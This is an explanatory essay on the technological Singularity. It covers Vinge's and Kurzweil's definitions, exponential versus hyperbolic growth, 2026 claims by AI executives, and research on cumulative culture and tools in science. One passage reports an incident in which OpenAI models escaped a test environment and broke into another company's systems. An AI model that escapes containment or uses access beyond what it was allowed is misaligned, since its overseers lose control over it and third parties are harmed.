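# Optimism and pessimism about the Singularity, and the case that tool-building drives human progress

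## What is the Singularity, and what is disputed about it?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change too fast for anyone to foresee or control. The idea rests on an older observation that people make tools, learn things with them, and use what they learn to make better tools. This loop seems to have sped up over the centuries. Some mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers concluded that it will speed up uncontrollably once machines can learn and make tools themselves. Others think that it will slow down, or that it was never a single loop. The dispute became public in 2026, when the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies announced that the Singularity was close or had already started.

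### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at zero. Its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it is undefined at zero.

As far as anyone knows, the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann were the first to apply the word "singularity" to human history. Von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of computing, was Ulam's friend for 25 years. After von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, from memory, and did not make clear which of them chose the word. He did not mention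 thinking machines. The sentence before it in his article is about von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) that the Singularity would follow from the creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence". He listed four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress. For Vinge, the Singularity required superhuman intelligence. Without it, he wrote, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

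Vinge's reason was an analogy with evolution. Natural selection is slow because it tries solutions out on living animals. People can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials much faster again would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a humanlike mind that runs faster, from "strong" superhumanity, a better kind of mind. Speed alone would not produce the strong kind, he suggested, since a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight.

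The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word more loosely in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He too expected machines to surpass human intelligence, but his Singularity is mainly a period of very fast technological change in which people merge with their computers. He predicted it by extending existing trends and made forecasts well past it, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that the old models fail at the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out this tension in 2007 and argued that the common definitions contradict one another.

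Two related terms are distinct from the Singularity. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. An *intelligence explosion*, a phrase the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1965, is a rapid, self-feeding rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of AI designs the next, but each improvement is half the size of the one before. If the first adds one unit of ability, the next adds a half and the next a quarter, so the total gain never exceeds two units, however many generations follow.

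### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In *hyperbolic growth*, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called a singularity. People who argue about the Singularity often call fast growth "exponential", but *exponential growth* has no singularity because each doubling takes the same time.

A quantity that doubles every eight years keeps growing forever but is finite at every date. If the first doubling takes eight years and each later one takes half as long as the one before (4 years, then 2, then 1, and so on), infinitely many doublings fit into 16 years.

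| Years elapsed | Every doubling takes 8 years | Doublings take 8, 4, 2, 1… years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 14 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 15 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 16 | 4 | no finite value |
| 80 | 1,024 | – |

The middle column follows the exponential formula 2^(t/8), where t is the number of years, and the right-hand column follows the hyperbolic formula 16/(16 − t), which has the same kind of singularity as 1/x. Exponential growth here has a constant rate of about 9 per cent a year, while the percentage rate of hyperbolic growth rises in proportion to the quantity itself. Some economists use the term "intelligence explosion" only for hyperbolic growth.

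Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a real process could follow the hyperbolic curve only until some limit stopped it. That might still be long enough to change a great deal. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on, since they agree exactly at year 8. Vinge conflated them when he wrote of "an exponential runaway" but expected each new generation of minds to arrive "on a still-shorter time scale", which is the hyperbolic pattern.

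### Two questions and four positions

Whether the Singularity will come and whether people should welcome it are separate questions, but the usual labels make them easy to confuse. An *optimist* expects advanced technology to be good for people, and a *pessimist* expects it to be bad. A *sceptic* doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, whether or not they think it would be good. Newspapers tend to call both Yudkowsky and the sceptics pessimists, although he believes in the power of the technology far more than they do.

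Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, believes in the Singularity and welcomes it. He said on a podcast in July 2026 that it will be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). But in the same interview he warned against "AI authoritarianism", in which the world entrusts itself to one model or company for the sake of safety.

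Yudkowsky also expects machines to improve themselves far beyond the human level, but he thinks the most likely result is that everybody dies. Vinge's view was somewhere between those of the two men. He professed a "rampant technological optimism" but admitted that he would rather watch the Singularity from a thousand years away.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, is a different kind of optimist. He expects innovation to keep improving people's lives but doubts that AI will set off an intelligence explosion. The two questions need to stay separate because a reader who knew only that Naam was optimistic about technology would guess wrong about his view of the Singularity.

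The remaining position belongs to people who doubt the explosion but still dislike where AI is going. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes nearest to it. His *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* called present AI poorly controlled and blamed greed for the industry's refusal to slow down. He doubts that any single moment will ever deserve to be called the Singularity, but he does not rule one out. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* also quotes him as saying that if there is one, it will not come in this decade.

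The second question means something slightly different for sceptics. Altman and Yudkowsky disagree about what an intelligence explosion would do to people, while sceptics such as Naam and Marcus disagree about what technology will do without one.

### The argument from tools

The case for expecting a Singularity from the history of tool-building has five steps.

1. Tools accumulate. People hand on techniques and improve them until no one person could have invented them alone.
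2. Better tools yield new knowledge, and new knowledge yields better tools.
3. This loop has speeded up over the course of history.
4. Machines can take over the loop, including the work of designing better machines.
5. Once they have done so, the loop runs away: each round comes sooner than the last, and human brains no longer set the pace.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about the past, which historians, archaeologists and economists can check. Step 4 is about what engineers can build. Step 5 is about how much each improvement helps with the next, and it does not follow from the other four. Someone can accept that the loop has sped up for thousands of years but think it did so exponentially, with no date at which it must explode. They can also accept that machines will design machines but expect the gains to shrink each round, as in the example of the halving improvements.

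Vinge saw that the argument might fail at step 4 and, to his credit, told readers what they would observe if it did. Computer hardware would stop improving at the old rate in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further progress needed. The world would have very powerful machines that never "woke up", and later generations might remember the period as both a golden age and the end of progress.

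The last step also stretches the meaning of "tool". Good had imagined a machine that people would keep under control. Vinge replied that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. If Vinge was right, the history of tools can support the argument only while the machines are still tools, and by step 5 they no longer are.

### Has it already begun?

Most of the people who declared in 2026 that the Singularity had arrived, or nearly arrived, did not mean what Vinge meant. The loosest claim came from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told their investors in August that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the brothers admitted the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 per cent in a year,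 the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service more than doubled, and the median new customer earned 50 per cent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. Such figures can show that business has changed abruptly, but not whether any machine is more intelligent than a person. Kahn also cites an analysis of census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones. That fits a simpler explanation, that AI agents have made it cheaper to run a company alone.

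Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Semafor, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that the word "means the era that we're in". On that reading the claim could hardly be false. He was more definite in his other remarks at the conference, reported in La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*. He said full artificial general intelligence (AI with the whole range of human mental abilities) was a few years away and would arrive through gradual improvement, not on a single day. He also proposed testing for it by giving a model nothing written after 1901 and seeing whether it can make the discoveries that Einstein published in 1905. If machines as capable as people are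 still some years off, then the Singularity has not begun by Vinge's definition, and "foothills" is a fair description.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October that the Singularity is here. Clark (2026) explained in *Import AI 477* that he meant AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, a definition that can be tested. He quoted Vinge in support, but his definition requires less than Vinge's, because a machine could speed up science a great deal without being more intelligent than the scientists. Mathematics may already meet Clark's condition. OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, also in October, and Kahn reports that mathematicians expect to need months, perhaps years, to understand the proofs. However, Clark's claim was about science as a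 whole, and one would expect mathematics to reach this point first because it needs no laboratories or clinical trials.

Altman's version is harder to define. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said in the July podcast, and ABC News explained this as the point at which AI can improve itself. That would be recursive self-improvement, which need not lead to an intelligence explosion. But in The Indian Express' fuller account, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he describes an exponential curve with no single tipping point. Every stretch of an exponential curve has the same shape, so the curve has no tipping point and gives no reason to date the start of the Singularity to 2026 rather than 2016.

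Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. The Week reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same image to argue that people might enter the Singularity without noticing, because someone who falls through the horizon feels no change. If so, the ordinariness of daily life is not evidence for or against Altman's claim. Bostrom saw only "first stirrings" of self-improvement in AI. He thought current systems couldn't keep learning, so working with one was like having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

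Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, came closest to Vinge's meaning. He had said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and on 22 November he added that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He was responding to news of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. An Anthropic researcher had said two days earlier that he had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Musk named no model and offered no evidence of his own, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The computer scientist Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. A correct proof would be an astonishing achievement, but LeCun's point would still stand. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week also quotes,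 conclude that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are both climbing. As long as machines are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind children at others, the question of whether they have what Vinge called "greater than human intelligence" has no clear yes-or-no answer.

Marcus, who complained that none of the executives had defined the word, went through the definitions and found that 2026 met none of them. People have not merged with computers. They can still see some way into the future, and no machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual task, which was Good's standard. His best argument concerns an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This sounds like the loss of control that the definitions describe, but Marcus replied that a person at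 OpenAI had started the test, that the company had not switched on its usual safeguards, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. His reply shows that people could have stopped the machines, but gives less assurance that they will. He also pointed to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. This weakens the more extravagant claims about jobs, but AI research could still be accelerating.

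## How do tools accumulate over generations?

The first step in the argument from tools is that they accumulate, which anthropologists call *cumulative culture*. Archery, for example, takes springy wood, a string that won't snap, straight shafts, feathers to steady them and sharp points. Few people who had never seen a bow would work all of that out in one lifetime. Hunters who grow up with bows learn the method young and can use their ingenuity to improve the arrow.

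### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but not back. Someone makes a small improvement, by design or by luck. Others copy it well enough that it outlives its inventor, and the next improvement starts from there. People also build new tools out of old ones. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) lists three ways to do this: chaining known elements together, recombining them, and putting them to a new use. A stone-tipped spear, for instance, joins a blade to a shaft with glue or binding, and its makers may already have known each part separately.

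Watching an expert is often not enough to learn a technique. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello cite experiments with modern volunteers which suggest that people could hardly learn to make some prehistoric tools alone or just by watching. Hafting, or fixing a stone to a handle, is especially hard because it requires skilful use of an adhesive. O'Madagain and Tomasello infer that the makers of such tools deliberately showed learners what to do.

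The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls a group of people who learn from one another a "collective brain". He argues that a society's inventiveness depends more on how many people exchange ideas, and how freely, than on how clever any of them is. If so, a society can become much more inventive without its members becoming more intelligent.

### Tools made by other animals

Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with stems, and New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from leaves. Many animals also learn habits from one another, so neither tools nor culture is exclusively human. Humans differ in how much their tools build on those of earlier generations. A termite stem is simple enough that a chimpanzee might discover its use unaided, and there is little sign that chimpanzees have developed it into something their ancestors could not have made. Vaesen and Houkes, in *Complexity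 and technological evolution*, cite a review that found the evidence for cumulative culture inconclusive in chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, macaques and crows, but not in humans.

### When stone tools became too complex for one inventor

Human ancestors probably began with tools like those chimpanzees use. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that they started flaking stone on purpose about 3.9 million years ago. That date is a statistical projection beyond the oldest known flaked tools, which are about 3.3 million years old.

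Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when stone tools became too complex for one person to plausibly invent. They counted the distinct steps in each method of toolmaking. For a baseline, they also counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, in the attempts of inexperienced stone-knappers, and in random flaking, none of which requires a tradition.

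Making a stone tool without knowledge accumulated over generations takes one to six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Stone tools stayed within that range from 3.3 million to 1.8 million years ago. For the next 1.2 million years, toolmakers used four to seven steps, barely more than a beginner might. After about 600,000 years ago, they used 5 to 18. Controlled fire, hearths and wooden structures also appear in the Middle Pleistocene (about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago). Cumulative culture may therefore be older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans.

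Accumulation could have begun earlier than this date. Wood, skin and fibre rarely survive, so earlier people may have had complicated tools that archaeologists will never find, and a method with few steps can still be hard to learn. But if the date is roughly right, human ancestors made stone tools for 2.7 million years without much accumulation, so making tools is evidently not enough to start the loop that the argument for a Singularity depends on.

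### Why the number of learners matters

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offered a mathematical explanation of why tools accumulate in some societies and not in others. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but occasionally a learner makes a lucky mistake or a successful experiment and surpasses the master. With more learners, the best of them is likely to be better. The average skill changes in each generation by

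Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill rises only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). The table gives the results for an easier and a harder skill when β is 1.

| | Easier skill (α = 6) | Harder skill (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Learners needed to prevent decline | about 230 | about 1,670 |
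| Change per generation with 4,000 learners | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| Change per generation with 1,000 learners | +1.5 | −0.5 |

If the pool shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, people gradually lose the harder skill but keep improving at the easier one. Good teaching helps because it reduces α, which lowers the number of learners a skill needs. More variation among the copies (a larger β) also helps, because it makes an exceptionally good copy more likely.

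The rate of improvement rises with the logarithm of the number of learners, so each doubling of the pool adds the same 0.69β. Going from 1,000 learners to 2,000 adds as much as going from one million to two million. In this model, a growing population speeds up progress, but with steeply diminishing returns.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues objected in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that no known society learns this way. Ethnographers report that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everybody copies a parent, or everybody copies the majority, the link between population and skill disappears.

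Henrich had already answered a similar objection from the anthropologist Dwight Read. *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich 2006) conceded that the assumption was unrealistic but pointed out that dropping it would strengthen his argument, because learners who cannot find the best teacher will lose a skill sooner. His original paper also included a version in which only a fraction of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. This slows progress or decline but does not change the number of learners needed.

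Henrich, Boyd and colleagues later replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* with further evidence that people learn first from their parents, then switch to someone else if that person is clearly better. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, yet Aka boys learn elephant hunting from great hunters. This answers most of the objection, because the link vanishes only if learners never look beyond their parents or the majority for a more skilful teacher. If they copied only their parents, an improvement could never spread outside the inventor's family.

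### Did the Tasmanians lose their tools?

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

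Some of the missing tools had once existed in Tasmania. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was one to 15, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared. Stone tools became finer over the same period, which fits the model's prediction that easier skills can improve while harder ones decay. Henrich calculated a pool of about 800 learners by taking an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact and excluding children, the elderly and the sex that did not practise a given craft.

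Vaesen and his colleagues dispute this history. Bone points, they wrote, are the only artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. After they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters, both of which are harder to make. Vaesen and his colleagues also credit the Tasmanians with seaworthy bark canoes, whereas Henrich described crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming in cold water.

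The evidence about fishing has a similar problem. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Henrich took this as a sign that people had stopped fishing. Another archaeologist has suggested that the older bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replied that it would be just as strange for islanders never to take up fishing as to abandon it. He may be right, but if the Tasmanians never fished, this is not an example of a society losing a skill it had accumulated.

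In their 2016 reply, Henrich and colleagues deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and said the theory depended little on it. The theory has other support, but Tasmania was the best-known case of a whole society's technology declining, and bone points alone are weak evidence of such a decline.

The loss of canoes in Melanesia is a simpler case. The ancestors of the Torres Islanders, in the north of Vanuatu, must have arrived by sea, so they probably had sturdy boats. But in the early twentieth century, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found their descendants using bamboo catamarans too flimsy for fishing or for leaving the immediate group of islands. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had lost canoes altogether, then slowly began to relearn how to build them. Both places had the materials they needed. Henrich admitted that Rivers' evidence was too sketchy to prove any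 particular model, and it does not show that a fall in population caused the losses.

### Population or environment?

If Henrich is right, larger societies should have larger and more complicated toolkits. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested this on the fishing gear of ten Pacific societies at about the time of early European contact. Earlier tests had used societies on continents, where nobody knew how much neighbouring groups learned from each other. Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tool in each society and the working parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, while a baited crab trap with a lever had 16. Larger societies had more kinds of tool, and their tools had more parts. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had far more kinds of tool than Malekula,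 with about 1,100, and Hawaii's tools had on average twice as many parts.

Ten societies make a small sample, and the result has not held everywhere. Vaesen and his colleagues found eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation. Only two, Kline and Boyd's and a study of 45 small food-producing societies, supported population as the explanation. Four of the other six found that tool complexity correlated only with environmental risk, and a fifth found that it correlated with both risk and how often people moved.

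Read had proposed a similar explanation, that people invest in specialised equipment where a failed hunt can mean starvation, because it makes failure less likely, but need only simple tools such as a stick where food is easy to find. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), Read argued that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data supported the population model.

Henrich answered environmental explanations for Tasmania's simple tools by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Its climate is as wet and windy as Tasmania's but colder, and its people also lived largely on seals, birds and shellfish. Yet they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. Making one kind of arrow took 14 steps and seven different tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This is good evidence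 against the idea that a cold coast made such tools useless. It is weaker against Read, who would expect people in a harsher place to have better equipment. Tasmania is still an oddity, though. In a comparison of six foraging peoples from temperate climates, the next simplest set of food-getting tools scored more than twice as high for complexity as Tasmania's.

The results look less contradictory if one separates farmers from foragers. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Mark Collard, one of the critics, and his colleagues studied 40 groups that produce their own food and found that population was the only significant predictor of their toolkits. It accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the number of parts, while the risk of losing food made no significant difference.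 An earlier study by Collard and others found no effect of population among 34 hunter-gatherer societies.

Henrich and his colleagues think the studies of foragers counted the wrong population. Their model depends on how many people share information, and a band of 50 that meets its neighbours every season may learn from thousands of people whom a census of the band would miss. Vaesen and his colleagues prefer to explain the farmers' results by specialisation, since larger societies often have full-time smiths or carpenters who can master difficult crafts because they need not learn everything else. Both explanations are plausible, but the first makes the theory difficult to test until researchers measure contact directly, because any small society with a rich toolkit might have learned from its neighbours.

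### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Laboratory experiments let researchers control group size and who learns from whom. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and his colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game for 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then chose which to attempt in each round. The net earned more but was easier to get wrong. Players could see how well others in their group had done and decide whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the arrowhead and lose the ability to make the net, while larger groups improved their designs more often.

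Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the right level of analysis depends on the question. A group can preserve a difficult skill through one good player even when its average player is poor, so the two sides may have been measuring different things.

Other experiments have also given mixed results. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, had 80 people work on jigsaw puzzles in chains, each continuing from what earlier participants had done. Those who saw three half-finished puzzles got further with each generation, while those who saw only one did not. Fay and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with paper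 planes. People who saw one earlier plane made planes that flew further over the generations, while people who saw two or four made no progress, perhaps because the extra examples overloaded their memories. Learners in Henrich's model effortlessly pick the best teacher out of thousands, but the paper plane results suggest that this choice can itself be a serious obstacle.

### Contact, specialists and loss

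Contact between groups gives learners better teachers, and it can also lead to new tools. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models populations that invent separately and sometimes exchange members. In the model, migrants bring together tools from different groups, and people can combine these into new ones. Some of the new tools help feed more people, and the larger population supports a larger toolkit. The economist Michael Kremer based a model of world history on a similar feedback between population and technology.

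*Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* finds that dividing a population into guilds can enlarge its toolkit but makes losses more likely, because fewer people know each craft. Even a society with very advanced tools could forget how to make some of them if an epidemic killed the specialists who knew how.

The simplest techniques seem much less likely to be lost. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) searched the dates of early African sites for gaps long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to flake stone, and found none (*A continuous record of early human stone tool production*). But people could have forgotten such an easy skill and reinvented it before a gap appeared, so the record doesn't prove that the tradition was unbroken. Complicated techniques are harder to reinvent, and Tomasello's ratchet is most likely to slip where a difficult craft depends on a few people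 who have little contact with outsiders and too few learners.

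## Do better tools produce new knowledge?

People can pass on and improve a technique for centuries without understanding why it works. The loop in the argument from tools also requires them to use their tools to discover things they could not otherwise have known, and then to build better tools with that knowledge. The history of science has many examples of this, but the steps do not always come in the same order, and some take a very long time.

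### Lenses

Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by about 1290, but more than 300 years passed before the telescope appeared. Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle-maker in the Netherlands, applied for a patent on one in 1608. Galileo heard of it the next year, built his own and improved it until it magnified about 20 times. In January 1610 he saw moons circling Jupiter, which showed that not everything in the sky went round the Earth. Later that year he began to see Venus go through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which was impossible in Ptolemy's Earth-centred system.

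Astronomers then wanted to know how the telescope worked. Johannes Kepler developed a theory of lenses and in 1611 used it to design a telescope with a wider field of view. Isaac Newton found that glass bends each colour of light by a different amount, which explained the coloured fringes that blurred telescope images. He wrongly concluded that no combination of lenses could remove the fringes, so in 1668 he built a better telescope that used a curved mirror instead.

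The microscope took longer. In the 1670s Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper, saw bacteria through tiny lenses that he had made himself. About 200 years passed before doctors generally accepted that such creatures cause disease. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe worked out the smallest detail that a light microscope can distinguish:

d = λ/(2NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light (550 nanometres) and a very good lens (NA = 1.4), d is about 200 nanometres. Most viruses are smaller than that, so even a perfectly polished lens would not make them visible.

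Max Knoll and Ernst Ruska got past this limit in the early 1930s with a microscope that used electrons, which have a far shorter wavelength than light. Ruska recalled in his Nobel lecture that when he began, he had not heard that electrons had a wavelength. He was disappointed to learn that his instrument would have a limit too, until he calculated how small that limit was.

### The steam engine

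Thomas Newcomen's engine began pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in England, in 1712. It wasted roughly 99 per cent of the heat from its fuel. In the 1760s James Watt cut the waste by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder stayed hot. Neither man had a correct theory of heat. The French engineer Sadi Carnot asked in 1824 how much work any engine could possibly get from a given amount of heat. In modern form, his answer is that the efficiency can never exceed

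1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

where both temperatures are in kelvin, counted from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 20°C (293 K) can turn at most 21 per cent of its heat into work. With steam at 550°C the limit is 64 per cent. Engineers could now see that they needed higher temperatures, and in the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine as close to Carnot's ideal as he could. He fell well short of it, but his engine was more efficient than the steam engines of his day.

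The steam engine is the standard example of a machine that came before its science. It did precede thermodynamics, but Newcomen's engine also depended on an earlier discovery. Its steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Evangelista Torricelli had shown in the 1640s that air has weight, after Italian engineers found that suction pumps could not raise water more than about ten metres. Historians disagree about how much of this science Newcomen knew. If he knew it, even indirectly, then pumps led to physics, which led to a better pump, which led to more physics.

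### DNA sequencing

In 1977 Frederick Sanger and his colleagues published a practical method for reading the order of the chemical letters in DNA. It relied on an enzyme that cells use to copy their DNA, so biologists had turned an earlier discovery into a tool for making new ones. The first human genome took an international project 13 years and about $3 billion. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost of sequencing a genome at $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022. The cost fell by a factor of about 180,000, halving every 14 months on average. It fell fastest after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once.

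Sequencing also led to an unexpected new tool. Biologists reading the DNA of bacteria noticed odd repeated sequences with short stretches of other DNA between them. In 2005 they found that many of these stretches matched the DNA of viruses. Bacteria keep them as a record of past infections and use them to recognise and cut up the same virus when it returns. By 2012 other researchers had adapted this defence into CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Medicine has benefited, but drugs did not become 180,000 times cheaper to develop, because new drugs still need years of trials in patients.

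### Do tools or ideas come first?

The historian Derek de Solla Price argued in *Of Sealing Wax and String* (1984) that new instruments usually come before new theories. In his account, someone finds a way of doing something new to nature, others apply it to whatever they can, and theorists then have to explain the results. He thought the steam engine had contributed far more to thermodynamics than thermodynamics had to the steam engine.

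Price was arguing against a view of science that many people associate with Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described long periods of routine work within a shared framework of ideas, or "paradigm", which scientists replace after a crisis. The physicist Freeman Dyson complained that Kuhn had generalised from quantum mechanics. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), Dyson counted about 20 revolutions in the past 500 years that began with tools and only seven that began with ideas: the quantum revolution and those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. *Transforming Technologies for Biology and Medicine in the 21st Century* quotes him as saying that new ideas explain old things, while new tools reveal "new things that have to be explained". An essay for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings gives two more examples, X-ray crystallography and nuclear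 magnetic resonance (NMR), which chemists use to work out the structure of molecules.

Dyson's ratio of about three to one depends on what he counted as a revolution and where he thought each began. He lists Newton's under ideas, but Newton needed prisms to discover what white light is made of. *Revolutionary Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) examined several great discoveries and found that each had a different mixture of origins, such as puzzle-solving, luck and inspiration. That seems more faithful to the history than treating tools and ideas as rival explanations.

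In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, divides useful knowledge into knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. The French confectioner Nicolas Appert knew how to preserve food by heating it in sealed jars, and published his method in 1810. Nobody knew that the heat worked by killing microbes until Louis Pasteur's research half a century later. Until then, canners could not explain why some batches spoiled or work out what else to try. Mokyr argues that most inventions before about 1800 stalled because their makers understood too little about why they worked to keep improving them. Progress continued afterwards because advances in each kind of knowledge began to produce advances in the other.

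The economist Brian Arthur argues in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that every technology combines earlier ones. A jet engine, for example, joins a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. He and Wolfgang Polak had tested the idea in 2006 with a computer program that wired simple logic circuits together at random. Whenever a combination performed a task on a list of useful ones, the program kept it as a part for later combinations. It eventually produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers, although there are more than 10^177,000 possible circuits with that many inputs and outputs. When Arthur and Polak took the easier tasks off the list, the program could not produce circuits for the difficult ones. Inventors may likewise need each intermediate step to be useful, which is not guaranteed.

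### Krauss's count of discoveries

Alexander Krauss, of the Spanish National Research Council and the London School of Economics, has tried to answer the question with statistics. His largest sample contains 761 major discoveries. It includes all 533 that won Nobel Prizes in science from 1901 to 2022, and he found the others in textbooks and encyclopedias, according to AcademicJobs. Krauss (2026) explains in *Discovery tools* that he traced a discovery to its tool by checking the publication that announced it and recording whether the discovery relied on a recently developed method or instrument that nobody had applied to that problem before.

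AcademicJobs reports that, by this measure, every major discovery depended on a new tool. Among the Nobel discoveries, 47 per cent used a tool that somebody else had invented, 25 per cent used one that the discoverers had built themselves, and in the remaining 28 per cent the discovery was itself a tool. This last group doesn't help test whether tools lead to discoveries, because it fits the claim by definition. For the others, the result depends heavily on Krauss's broad definition of a tool, which includes statistical and computational methods as well as instruments and so makes a figure of 100 per cent less surprising.

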